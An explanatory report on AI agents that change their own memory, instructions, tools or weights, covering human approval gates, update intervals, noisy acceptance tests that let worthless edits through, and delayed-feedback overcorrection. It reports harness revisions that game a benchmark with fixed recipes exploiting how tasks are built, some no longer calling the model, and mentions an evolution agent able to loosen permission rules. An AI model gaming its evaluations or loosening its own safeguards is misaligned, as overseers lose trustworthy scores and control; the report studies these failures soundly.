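# How often a deployed AI system should be allowed to change itself: update frequency, feedback delay and tracing effects to causes

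## What it means for a deployed system to change itself, and how the loop is timed

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (a neural network that reads and produces text) to carry out tasks with tools, such as searching files, running code, looking up orders or issuing refunds. The first agents changed only when their makers released a new version. Many now also change between releases, as people use them. ChatGPT, the most familiar case, has saved memories of its users since April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, and since April 2025 a background process has also drawn memories from past chats. If a user is going to Singapore in July, the 2026 version of that process later changes the note about the trip to say that they went.

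*Self-modification*, or an *update*, is a lasting change that a system makes, or causes through its own experience, to its memory, instructions, tools, code or weights (the numbers that training sets in its neural network). Kargwal points out in *Self-improving agents*, a guide on the site of the monitoring company Arize, that an agent can retry a failed step or criticise its own answer and still begin the next task exactly as it began the last one. If a refund tool rejects "12.50" and the agent tries again with "1250", the agent has modified itself only if it also makes a lasting change, such as writing "the refund tool expects cents" into a file that it loads every morning. A change also counts as self-modification when the agent's experience prompts it but other software or an engineer carries it out.

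### The parts that can change

The *harness* is everything around the model that shapes an agent's behaviour: instructions, memory, tools and control code. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SEAGym*, a test environment for agents that update themselves, write the agent at step $t$ as a pair, $A_t = (M, H_t)$, where $M$ is the fixed model and $H_t$ the harness at that moment. An update rule $U$ produces the next harness from the old one, the latest batch of tasks $B_t$, the record of what the agent did $\mathcal{T}_t$ and the feedback it received $F_t$:

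$$H_{t+1} = U(H_t, B_t, \mathcal{T}_t, F_t)$$

Memory is the part of a system that changes most casually. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes notes for itself during a session about the user's preferences, corrections and deadlines. This feature is on by default for local sessions, and the top of the notes' index (at most 200 lines or 25 kilobytes) loads at the start of every later conversation. People write Claude Code's standing instructions in a separate file, but the model receives both as text at the start of a conversation, and neither strictly binds it. A note that reads "always run the tests first" therefore works as an instruction, whether a person or Claude Code wrote it. Other systems revise their instructions directly. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that improves its prompts and its retrieval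 of documents without changing the underlying language model.

Skills are written procedures for a kind of task. In Hermes, an open agent from Nous Research, "user prefers dark mode" belongs in memory, which is always in view. "How to deploy to Kubernetes" is a skill, perhaps hundreds of lines long, and takes up no context until the agent loads it. Tools go further than skills because they are code that runs. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an agent that computes response times from server logs and starts to fail when someone renames a field in those logs. The agent could append a note about the failure, which it might not find again, or it could write and keep a small parser for the new format, with a test.

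Control code determines how the rest of the system runs, including how often it retries, which model handles which request, and when it stops to ask a person. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes an "evolution agent" that only edits these operating conditions for the agents that do the work. It can add an approval step before risky commands or change a permission rule, so it can loosen safeguards as well as tighten them. The last part that can change is the weights. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on user reactions as often as every five hours.

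A wrong note about one user harms only that user, while a wrong retry rule can harm every task the agent performs, including tasks unrelated to the failure that prompted the rule. Zheng and colleagues observe this of harness edits generally. Changes to some parts are also harder to undo than changes to others, and changes to weights are among the hardest.

### Who proposes and who approves

Lin and colleagues separate proposing a change from deciding whether to accept it. The system now in use is the *incumbent*, and the proposed replacement is the *candidate*. For each proposed change $\Delta_t$, a gate, which may be a set of automatic tests or a human reviewer, returns $c_t = 1$ or $c_t = 0$. If $c_t = 1$, the system *commits*, meaning that the candidate becomes the new incumbent. If $c_t = 0$, nothing changes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) adds the question of whether one user,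 one code repository or everyone receives the change, which the formula does not specify.

Products differ widely in whether and when they check a change. Claude Code saves its own notes without asking, and the user can read, edit or delete them afterwards. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* reports that Google's Gemini CLI applies no automatically extracted memory or skill until someone approves it. GitHub Copilot validates a remembered fact about a repository when it is about to use it. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers using its Managed Agents service can choose whether a scheduled process rewrites an agent's memory automatically or holds the changes for review.

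In some designs, the kind of change determines whether a human must approve it first. The agent in *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), which maintains software for writing fast programs on Huawei's Ascend chips, runs continuously and adds pages to a shared knowledge base by itself, marked as awaiting human review. When it observes a need to change the code, it opens a request with the evidence attached, and a human maintainer decides whether to merge it. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes letting agents revise their own playbooks, but no language-model agent may write to the field that records how much each skill may do without supervision, and only a person may raise that level. This design is a proposal with no deployment data.

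Self-modification differs from a company's release of a new model, for which staff choose the training data and the release date, test one version, and offer it to many people under one name. A self-modifying agent's changes come from its own deployment and often reach only one user or project. Claude Code's notes stay on one machine, so two programmers with the same model and software version can have agents that behave differently after a month, and the model's name no longer identifies the system. Kargwal proposes giving every persistent change a version boundary, which for a memory may be just a snapshot and a record of where each entry came from. Without one, a team cannot reliably connect a later failure to the memory, prompt or code responsible. Cursor's updates fall between the two cases because they come from use but change the weights that the company serves to its users.

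### One turn of the loop

A hypothetical agent handles refund requests for an online shop, in 200 conversations a day. It is allowed to change its own instructions every night at 03:00.

On 31 May the agent acts by answering that day's 200 customers, and it leaves its instructions alone while it does so. Lin and colleagues recommend this separation because otherwise nobody can reproduce what happened in a given conversation. The shop's software collects results, such as transcripts, tool errors and the star ratings customers give at the end of a chat. In the evening the agent reads these, notices that fourteen customers grew annoyed when it asked for an order number they had already typed, and proposes a new instruction to search the conversation and the customer's email address before asking. It tests this candidate by replaying a stored set of old conversations. The candidate does no worse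 than the current version, so the system commits the change at 03:00 on 1 June. The shop then observes whether customers stay satisfied. It counts a conversation as resolved only if the customer does not come back with the same problem within seven days.

Real systems often shorten this cycle, most often by skipping the test. Claude Code decides what to note by predicting whether the information would be useful in a future conversation. OpenClaw, an open personal agent, has more elaborate checks on its nightly memory revision. According to its *Dreaming* document, an entry must pass thresholds for its overall score, how often the agent has recalled it and how many different queries brought it up. The software also rejects any rewrite that removes more than a quarter of the earlier entries. These checks sensibly limit what enters memory and how much it displaces, but none of them measures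 whether the agent does its work better the next day.

### The timeline

The shop wants 600 conversations before it trusts a figure. For the instruction about order numbers, which may go by the name change A, the calendar looks like this:

| 03:00 on | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Change A goes live |
| 2 June | Change B goes live, and another change follows every night |
| 4 June | The agent has handled 600 conversations since change A |
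| 11 June | Seven days have passed for the last of those 600 customers, so the shop can judge change A |
| 13 June | After two days to decide, test and deploy, the first change that uses the result of A goes live |

Four quantities describe the timing:

- The *update interval* is the time, or the number of tasks, between one change going live and the next. Here it is one day, or 200 conversations.
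- The *outcome lag* is the time from a change going live until its effect can be judged: ten days.
- The *loop latency* is the time from a change going live until a further change based on its results can go live. It equals the outcome lag plus the time to decide, test and deploy, so twelve days.
- The *overlap* is the number of further changes that go live before the effect of one change is known, roughly the outcome lag divided by the update interval. Ten days divided by one day gives ten.

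So the agent changes itself ten more times before anyone knows whether change A helped. It bases those changes on feedback that arrives sooner, which in this shop means star ratings and tool errors. The 600 conversations also don't isolate the effect of change A, because only the first 200 took place under A without B. If the shop made each change wait for the results of the previous one, the agent could update only every twelve days, or about 30 times a year instead of 365.

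The outcome lag depends on the measure as much as on the agent. A malformed call to the refund tool shows up in seconds, a bad rating the same day, and a returning customer after a week. A real example of a longer lag comes from LinkedIn, where Wang and colleagues tested the company's system for two weeks, randomly assigning users to the old or the new workflow. The share of cancellation requests users completed without human help rose by 4.8 percentage points. If an agent changed nightly and judged each change by a test of that length, its overlap would be 14. Because the experiment judged the new workflow as a whole, the gain can't be attributed to any single prompt.

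Producing a candidate also takes time. In Anthropic's *Dreams*, the memory-rewriting process for Managed Agents, one job reads up to 100 past sessions and typically runs for minutes to a few hours. That delay hardly matters when outcomes take ten days to arrive, but it would matter a great deal to an agent that could judge its changes within an hour.

### Two different things called a slow loop

People call a loop slow either when results arrive late or when changes go live rarely, in large bundles. The refund agent's results arrive late, but its changes are very frequent. The opposite would be true if the shop could judge any edit within an hour, say by whether the refund went out in the right amount, but released edits only every four weeks, 28 at a time.

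When results arrive late, the agent acts on outdated information. On 5 June, the customers who return to complain are people it served in May, before change A. An agent that reads their complaints may try to fix the order-number problem a second time. That mistake is unlikely with the four-week bundle, because the results of the last release arrive long before the next one. But a fault discovered on day two stays live until day 28, and the 28 edits are evaluated only as a group. If the shop's numbers improve, three bad edits may go unnoticed among 25 good ones.

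The distinction matters because releasing more often, the obvious fix for rare changes, makes the problem of late results worse. Each release contains fewer edits and repairs go out sooner, but results arrive no earlier and more changes overlap. Releasing less often reduces the overlap. But how often changes go live and how much each one contains are separate settings, so if the agent still drafts an edit every night and saves them all up, the shop replaces ten overlapping changes with one bundle of edits whose effects it can't separate.

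### Intervals in use

Some systems change on a schedule. Hermes saves skills as it works, and a second process, which Nous Research's *Curator* documents, tidies the collection at most once every seven days by default, and only after the agent has been idle for two hours. Other systems change when enough evidence has accumulated. In *Trace2Policy* (2026), whose agent audits shipping records, a revision begins after five similar errors and usually alters one or two rules. Human auditors already check every case, so finding the errors takes no extra work. The interval between revisions depends on the error rate. A mistake that happens once a day triggers a revision after five days, while one that happens fifty times a day triggers a revision within hours. In the production system that *Trace2Policy* evaluates, however, a human curator wrote the rules, revising them daily for 22 days. The customer-service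 agent in *CARE* (2026) changes only after a candidate change has passed a series of checks.

| Update interval | What changes | What a change must pass | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| During a session, when a note seems useful | Claude Code's memory | No approval; the user can edit or delete it later | Anthropic |
| After a complex task | Hermes's skills | Often the user's consent | Nous Research |
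| As often as every five hours | Composer's weights | Automatic test suites | Jackson and colleagues |
| Nightly at 03:00, by default | OpenClaw's long-term memory | Score thresholds and a cap on removals | OpenClaw |
| Seven days or more, by default | Hermes's skill collection | No approval; a snapshot allows reversal | Nous Research |
| After five similar errors | Rules for auditing shipping records | A rerun of historical cases | *Trace2Policy* |
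| When a candidate passes every gate | A customer-service agent | Simulation, inspection of transcripts, live comparison with the incumbent, approval | *CARE* |

Several of these figures show how often a system can change, so the actual interval between changes can be longer. Claude Code does not save a note in every session, and on some nights OpenClaw finds nothing worth promoting. More importantly, OpenClaw's nightly run and Hermes's weekly run start on a schedule, whether or not the effect of the previous run has been measured.

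A shorter interval lets a system recover from failures sooner but gives it less data for judging each edit. If a supplier changes its order format on 2 June and the refund agent begins to fail, the agent may recover after 200 bad conversations with nightly updates, but may go through 2,400 with a twelve-day interval. However, a satisfaction rate of 80% measured on one day's 200 conversations has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points over twelve days, so a one-point improvement can't be distinguished from noise after one day. Larsen and Moghaddam, who want agents to learn on several timescales at once, acknowledge that loops that close quickly and with little effort can oscillate or react to noise, and they list a slower schedule for policy changes as one way to damp this. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* describes the same tension in the gate that accepts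 or rejects updates: a permissive gate lets stale memories and conflicting skills accumulate, while a conservative one may reject useful adaptations. It proposes setting the threshold by how much damage a bad update could do, but this doesn't settle how many bad updates a given interval lets through.

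## How accepting changes on noisy scores accumulates errors

The number of bad updates that get through depends first on the rule for accepting a candidate. Most self-modifying agents run the candidate on a set of test tasks and keep it if it scores higher than the current version. For example, *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026), a system that rewrites a multimodal agent's harness, submits one candidate per round and accepts it if accuracy rises on a fixed validation set. The refund agent's nightly replay of old conversations is slightly looser because it also accepts ties.

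A *false commit* is a committed change that brings no real improvement. A scientist who tests fifty worthless drugs on small groups of patients and publishes whichever look good will publish several. Statisticians therefore demand stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. An agent that proposes an edit every night also runs a long series of tests, but its rule for accepting edits never gets stricter. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to p-hacking, the practice of trying one analysis after another until something looks significant.

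### Fifty worthless edits

Suppose an agent solves 70% of the tasks it meets, the test set has 40 tasks, and a proposed edit has no effect. The current and edited versions attempt the 40 tasks independently. Because language models vary from one attempt to the next, each version gets about 28 right, give or take three. They tie about 10% of the time, and each wins half of the rest. A rule that accepts higher scores would therefore accept this edit about 45% of the time, or 55% if it also accepts ties.

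If the agent scores both versions afresh each time, it accepts about 23 of 50 such proposals, none of which improves it. If it saves effort by reusing the incumbent's old score, a new candidate has to beat the luckiest score so far, and the agent accepts only about three of the 50. But the recorded score climbs to around 85%, 15 points above the 70% of tasks the agent actually solves, so an edit that really adds five points will usually fail to beat it.

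Edits that have no effect cause churn, but only harmful edits lower accuracy. By the same arithmetic (with both versions scored afresh), an edit that lowers true accuracy from 70% to 65% is accepted a little over a quarter of the time, and one that raises it to 75% is accepted about 65% of the time. The rule is therefore roughly 2.4 times as likely to accept the helpful edit as the harmful one. If harmful proposals outnumber helpful ones by more than 2.4 to one, the agent gets worse on average, even though every change it accepts scored higher than the version it replaced. With eight harmful and two helpful edits of this size among the 50, the agent would lose four or five percentage points of accuracy.

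Halving the noise in the scores takes a test set four times as large, while the number of comparisons keeps growing for as long as the agent runs. Using fresh tasks for every comparison would stop the agent from adapting to old ones, but someone has to supply the correct answers for each new set.

### The usual rule in small models

ZayxShawn tried the rule on three Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, all tiny by current standards. Each model solved grade-school maths problems under a prompt of standing instructions, and a separate language model proposed one edit to that prompt per round. The accept rule used the same 40 test problems every round. ZayxShawn then audited each decision on 120 other problems and counted an accepted edit as a false commit if accuracy on those problems did not rise.

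In one experiment no large improvement was available, and the agents answered with the ordinary randomness of a deployed model. Under the usual rule they kept changing anyway:

| Model | Changes committed per run | False commits | Change in audited accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 |

When ZayxShawn's stricter test replaced the usual rule, the agents committed fewer than one change per run, and their scores stayed within about a point of their starting values.

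The evidence for churn is much stronger than the evidence for harm. These averages come from three runs per model, and the loss at 1.5 billion parameters has a standard deviation of 7 points, more than twice the loss itself. The largest model had thirteen false commits per run without getting worse. The audit is also an estimate from only 120 problems, so it will mislabel some edits with small effects. ZayxShawn doesn't state how many rounds a run had, so the counts can't be converted to a rate per proposal.

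In the other experiment, with five runs per model, ZayxShawn made a real improvement possible by planting a harmful instruction in the prompt that the proposer could remove. Under the usual rule the agents committed 3.0 to 3.4 changes per run, 30 to 42% of them false, while the stricter test accepted only the repair. At 1.5 billion parameters, both rules gave a gain of 57 points. At 3 billion, the stricter test gave an average gain of 74 points with a standard deviation of 4, while the usual rule gave 54 points with a standard deviation of 30 because harmful commits ruined some of the runs. With five runs, the difference between those averages could be chance, but the difference in spread is large. Similar experiments on a second set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions showed the same pattern.

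### A commit test that works by betting

ZayxShawn's test treats each comparison as a bet on the candidate:

1. Both versions attempt the same task. If both succeed or both fail, the task tells the agent nothing and drops out.
2. If only the candidate succeeds, that is a win. If only the incumbent succeeds, that is a loss.
3. The stake starts at 1, and the agent bets half of it on every task that separates the versions. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it.
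4. If the stake reaches 20, the agent commits the candidate. If the tasks run out first, it keeps the incumbent.

In symbols, with $w = 1$ for a win, $w = 0$ for a loss and $\lambda$ for the fraction bet, the stake $E$ changes by

$$E \leftarrow E \cdot (1 + \lambda(2w - 1)), \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins a separating task at most half the time. The average multiplier is then at most ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the game lasts. The agent can therefore check the stake after every task and stop as soon as it reaches 20. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone checks it repeatedly and stops when the result looks favorable.

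Seven straight wins bring the stake to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so a candidate needs at least eight wins to pass. With one loss it needs ten, because nine wins and a loss give only 19.2. If one task in ten separates the two versions, eight straight wins take about 80 tasks. This need for evidence limits how often the system can change, so a commit test is a kind of rate limit. An agent that gets 20 new scored tasks a day can justify at most one such change every four days, even if its schedule permits more.

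Few real candidates win every time. If one task in ten separates the versions, the typical cost looks like this:

| Share of separating tasks the candidate wins | Real gain | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | About 80 |
| 70% | 4 points | About 400 |
| 60% | 2 points | About 1,500, and only with a smaller bet |

The last row needs a smaller bet. If each bet is half the current stake, three wins and two losses multiply the stake by 0.84. A candidate that wins 60% of the separating tasks is a real improvement, but its stake tends to shrink, and running more tasks only makes a commit less likely. Betting a fifth of the stake fixes this, but makes the stake grow more slowly for strong candidates.

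To pass ZayxShawn's gate on 40 tasks, each used once, a candidate has to win at least eight more tasks than it loses, a measured gain of 20 points. The planted repairs easily exceeded that threshold. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault, worth about 18 points, the agents recovered 14 on average. The gate let almost no noise through, as expected with such a high threshold, but its success with huge gains is little evidence of how well it would work for edits worth a point or two. A simpler paired test, with the number of tasks fixed in advance, did about as well in the main experiments. Most of the benefit seems to come from demanding real evidence at all, while the betting version stops early and so used about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule.

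The experiments cover only prompt edits, with one family of small models and one proposer. The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so fifty worthless candidates, each with up to a 5% chance of being accepted, could still produce two or three false commits in a run.

### One error budget for a whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set out to limit the chance of even one false commit over an agent's whole life. Their starting point is the Gödel machine, a program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, which rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite helps. Wu and colleagues accept statistical evidence in place of proof, and they spread one error budget over all the tests. With a total budget $\delta$ of 5%, test number $k$ may use

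$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow. In betting terms, the stake must reach 40 on the first test and 2,200 on the tenth.

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each, in which a program adjusted its settings for a numerical calculation. When the program committed any candidate that looked better on eight tasks, 76.5% of the runs contained at least one false commit, and each of those runs included a change that made the program worse. With the error budget, they observed no false commits, and final performance rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test on each candidate did equally well with slightly fewer evaluations. In a stricter version of the same task, even the eight-task rule made no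 false commits, so the extra evaluations had no benefit.

A shrinking budget makes real improvements harder to confirm. In a second simulation, one modest but real gain had a 29% chance of being confirmed at the 5% level and less than a 5% chance at the level of the tenth test. The budget led to fewer false commits than a separate 5% test for each candidate, but nearly all of those it prevented were edits with no effect. The program ended up worse off because it also missed useful edits. Whether a run-level guarantee is worth having therefore depends on how much harm a false commit can do.

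Wu and colleagues also tried the budget on a neural network that classifies images. The first candidate gained 11.7 points during development and 11.9 on the confirmation images, so they committed it. The second was the best of three alternatives in development, where it gained 0.43 points, but it lost 0.02 points on the confirmation images. The usual rule would have accepted both candidates.

### Good changes lost to noise

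Noise also makes an agent reject good changes. *ScienceClaw* (2026), a test of agents that revise themselves while doing scientific work, calculates how a simple safeguard affects which edits are accepted. In its example, where an edit affects two test tasks, the safeguard lowers the chance of accepting a worthless edit from 17% under the usual rule to 1%, but it also lowers the chance of accepting an edit that usually helps from 65% to 25%.

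Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, generated 288 changes to an agent that solves data-science coding problems. They accepted a change only if 48 test tasks gave strong evidence that it fixed failures without disturbing what already worked, and two changes passed. On other tasks, with three attempts at each, between 26% and 39% of the changes appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agent had produced them. Those percentages are very uncertain, but fresh runs confirmed that at least one rejected change improved the score by more than five points. Cai and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, verifying a change takes more testing as an agent approaches a perfect score, because the remaining gains are smaller. An agent that keeps the same test set may therefore stop improving while good changes still exist.

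A wrong rejection has lasting effects if the agent learns from it. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VHarness-SRSI*, examined more than 4,000 candidate harnesses for answering questions about videos. They break the measured advantage $\hat{\delta}$ of a candidate over the incumbent into four parts:

$$\hat{\delta} = \Delta + S - \omega + \varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true gain on new questions, $S$ is improvement that helps only on the test questions, $\varepsilon$ is noise, and $\omega$ is the luck in the incumbent's score. The incumbent was chosen because it scored highest, so its recorded score is probably too high, as in the example of the fifty edits. This inflated score put each new approach about one point behind from the start. In searches that could edit the whole harness, the comparisons would detect a real one-point gain less than a fifth of the time. Of the rejected candidates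 that Lin, Dong and colleagues tested on new questions, 37% beat the incumbent.

Two runs with the same settings both tried showing the model more frames of each video. In one, the model answered ten more of 450 questions correctly after the change, and the agent kept adding frames. In the other, it answered ten fewer correctly, and the agent noted in its memory that the idea was exhausted and never exceeded 16 frames. That one unlucky comparison kept the agent from pursuing a useful change for the rest of the run. Across twelve runs, those that expanded the number of frames reached 67.6% on new questions, while those that stayed near 16 reached 64.9%.

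### Held-out selection

The term $S$ comes from how the agent drafts its edits, not from luck. If an agent drafts its edits from the same tasks on which it scores them, it can write instructions that solve only those tasks. *Held-out selection* means scoring candidates on tasks the agent did not use to draft them.

Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, built an agent called RSEA that repeatedly rewrites a short text of strategy, skills and procedures. It scores each rewrite on separate validation tasks, and its final version must score strictly higher than every earlier one, including the original agent with no added text. In WebShop, a simulated online store, every rewrite did worse on validation, so RSEA kept the original agent and scored 0.437, about the same as the plain agent's 0.429. Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that keeps rewriting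 its notes without such a check, scored 0.136. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 70.7%, slightly better than RSEA's 69.3%, and both beat the plain agent's 64.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues blame the collapse in WebShop on the missing check, but the two methods also differ in what they write and when. Removing the check from RSEA is a cleaner comparison. Without it, RSEA scored 100% on the ALFWorld tasks it had learned from and 66.7% on new ones, compared with 67.3% on new ones with the check. Held-out selection here made the agent's score a much better measure of how well it did on new tasks, but hardly changed how well it did on them.

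It also doesn't fix the noise problem, because RSEA still keeps whatever raises the score on a small set that it reuses. On a set of customer-service tasks, its validation score rose from 20% to 36% over successive rewrites, but it then solved 24 of 60 test tasks, one fewer than the plain agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found the same with much stronger models. They let Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini revise their harnesses on 45 command-line tasks, chose the best revision on 10 more and tested it on another 34. The average gain was zero. With only ten validation tasks, one lucky success raises the score by ten percentage points, so the winning revision could easily have been chosen by chance. Revision did help in long games with detailed feedback, where Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra adapted their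 harnesses to each game separately. Scores were about 80% higher on one set of games and 11% higher on another than with repeated attempts under a fixed harness.

Information about the validation tasks can also leak back to the proposer. In *VERSE* (2026), another system for revising harnesses, the optimizer never sees the validation tasks, but their scores guide its later edits and the final choice, so the final validation score can still be too high. Lin, Dong and colleagues found that 54% of a difference in validation score carried over to new questions when the proposer learned only which questions the agent got right, along with counts such as the number of tool calls. This fell to 30% when the proposer could also read the questions and watch the videos. The share due to noise hardly changed, so the proposer was using the extra information to fit the validation questions.

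Even testing on withheld tasks may not reveal overfitting. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) attributes 89% of the gains from harness revision on ALFWorld to overfitting, although the agents scored almost perfectly on tasks withheld from them. Some of the revised harnesses contained fixed recipes that exploited how the benchmark builds its tasks, and the most extreme ones no longer called the language model.

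### Errors that feed later errors

Many products save memories without any test. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied two such methods, in which an agent writes lessons after a web-browsing task and consults them in later ones. They ran each experiment three times with GPT-5-mini. Adding memory increased the variation between identical runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 tasks in the code-hosting service GitLab, the gap between the best and worst run grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points. Three runs are few for measuring variation. The evidence from other models is also weaker, since memory increased variation in 7 of 12 comparisons with one and 5 of 12 with another.

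The order of the tasks mattered more. WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, usually presents them roughly from easy to hard. In that order, one of the two methods gained 1.5 points over an agent without memory, which Ye and colleagues could not distinguish from noise. When they shuffled the tasks, the same method lost 4.5 points on average over two shuffles. Real users don't send their easy requests first, so the shuffled result is probably the better guide to deployment. On a second benchmark that relies more on images, however, this method kept a small gain in any order.

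Some of the memories show how a single error spreads. In tasks about travel times, the map website sometimes failed to load, and the agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. The benchmark occasionally marked such an answer correct, so the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier it did so, the more often it used the formula in later tasks. In another case, the agent correctly answered that a customer had spent $0.00, but faulty scoring software marked the answer wrong because it expected "0". The agent then wrote itself a note to look for purchases under other accounts.

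Ye and colleagues gave the memory writer the scoring criteria, the website's error messages and a clearer account of which actions were possible. This recovered 31% of the loss, but in both shuffled orders the agent still did worse than one with no memory.

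## How delayed results cause overcorrection

An agent that acts on old results can keep correcting an error it has already fixed. This can happen even when every measurement is exact, so larger test sets and stricter commit rules, which reduce errors from noise, don't help.

### The simplest model

Suppose users want answers of 400 words and an agent writes 500. Every night the agent reads an exact report of the excess and edits its instructions to remove 80% of the reported amount. If the report describes the current version, the excess falls from 100 words to 20 and then to 4. But if reports take so long to compile that each describes the agent as it was two versions earlier, the first three all give the original excess of 100 words. The agent cuts 80 words three times, which makes its answers 140 words too short.

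If $e_t$ is the error of version $t$, $k$ the share of the measured error that each change removes, and $d$ the number of versions by which the measurement is out of date, then

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k\,e_{t-d}$$

With $k = 0.8$, the error in words develops like this:

| Night | Current results ($d=0$) | One version old ($d=1$) | Two versions old ($d=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
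| 1 | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| 2 | +4 | −60 | −60 |
| 3 | +1 | −76 | −140 |
| 4 | 0 | −28 | −156 |
| 6 | 0 | +55 | +4 |
| 8 | 0 | −15 | +215 |
| 13 | 0 | +22 | −320 |

With results one version old, the agent overshoots but settles after three or four weeks. With results two versions old, each swing is larger than the last. In general, the error settles only if

$$0 < k < 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}\right)$$

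This limit is 2 for $d=0$, 1 for $d=1$, 0.62 for $d=2$ and 0.28 for $d=5$. It is the smallest $k$ at which the error swings forever without growing or shrinking. Substituting $e_t = z^t$ into the equation gives $z^d(1-z) = k$. In a steady swing, $z = e^{i\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle by which the swing advances at each update. Since $k$ is a positive real number, the left side must be too. The smallest positive $\theta$ that satisfies this is $\pi/(2d+1)$, where the left side equals $2\sin(\theta/2)$, which is the limit. A full swing takes $2\pi/\theta$, or $4d+2$, updates.

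Yang, Zhang and colleagues proved this limit in *PipeMare* (2019) for neural networks trained across many processors, where corrections to the weights arrive late. Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues derived it independently in *At Stability's Edge* (2019). They tested it by training an image classifier until it settled, adding a delay, and enlarging the corrections until the network left its solution. The largest safe correction shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the delay, as the formula predicts. Itkin's *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) traces the result to a more general delay equation whose exact stability conditions Kuruklis established.

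Real swings eventually stop growing, if only because an answer can't have fewer than zero words. When Itkin simulated a related network model that capped the size of each correction, swings still began at about the predicted limit, but they stayed bounded.

Delay is a much bigger problem for the online shop's refund agent, which changes every night, than for the answer-length agent. Eleven further changes go live between change A and the first change that uses A's result, so $d$ is 11 and the limit is about 0.14. If the agent removes more than about a seventh of a measured fault each night, it will overshoot further every time. A full swing would last about 46 days, so staff could easily mistake it for a change in the customers.

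### Smaller changes or longer waits

An agent can keep its swings from growing by making $k$ smaller or by waiting until $d$ is zero. For long delays, the largest safe $k$ is close to $\pi/(2d+1)$, so doubling the delay roughly halves it.

If the answer-length agent with results two versions old removes 20% of the measured error each night instead of 80%, the excess falls to 80, 60, 40, 24, 12 and then 4 words, and the agent later overshoots by only 4 words. It can instead remove 80% on the first night, change nothing for two nights, and act again on the fourth, when the first result has arrived. The excess is 20 words for the first three nights and 4 words from the fourth. Waiting brings the error under 10 words in four nights, compared with six for smaller changes.

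Waiting for results and making smaller changes both take longer to work as the delay grows. Waiting also delays the repair of new faults, as any longer update interval does. Making smaller changes lets the agent start a repair sooner and limits the damage from any single misleading report. An agent that waits can partly limit that damage too by pooling several nights' reports, since they all describe the same version.

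An agent that edits text can wait for results more easily than it can control $k$, which measures the effect of an edit. It can't know in advance whether "be brief" will remove 20 words from its answers or 200. Counting edited words doesn't help, because a single "never" can change every answer. Waiting only requires tracking time, and it leaves a wide margin for misjudgment. An agent that aims to remove 80% of an error and waits for each result stays stable unless its edits have more than 2.5 times the intended effect.

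Even without a delay, an agent can overcorrect if $k$ is above 2. This may have happened to a blogger who let a personal assistant rewrite its description of itself every night. The assistant noted that its answers were too long, wrote shorter ones the next day, then found those too short, and the swings widened. Late results produce slower cycles, so swings that reverse every day are better explained by edits that are too strong. But this account is one person's recollection, without measurements.

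An agent could also keep making changes every night if it subtracted the expected effect of earlier changes whose results haven't arrived yet. In the answer-length example, it would see on the second night that it had already removed 80 of the reported 100 words. People often fail to do this. In the Beer Game, a management exercise, four players run a supply chain from retailer to factory, and each decides every week how much to order from the next player up. Deliveries usually take two weeks, and many players forget what they have already ordered and order it again.

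### Language models under delayed correction

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models play all four roles in the Beer Game. Even when customer demand was identical, small differences in early orders grew from week to week and from the retailer up to the factory. Giving each agent a fixed budget was effective at limiting this growth because it prevented huge orders after a shortage. The choice of model mattered more. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, and the best configuration, which used a different small model, had costs up to 80% lower than those of student teams. These agents place orders and don't modify themselves, and delay doesn't explain all of the swings because some of the instability comes from the models' randomness.

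Itkin tested the delay more directly, with groups of language-model agents estimating the answers to eight numerical questions. A separate program that had the right answers suggested corrections worth half of each agent's error, using either the current error or the error from five rounds earlier. Half is below the limit of 2 for current corrections but above the limit of 0.28 for late ones, so the model predicts that only late corrections will cause growing swings. Clear errors on both sides of the right answer appeared in 58% to 100% of runs with late corrections, depending on which of six language models Itkin used, and in at most 4% of runs with current corrections.

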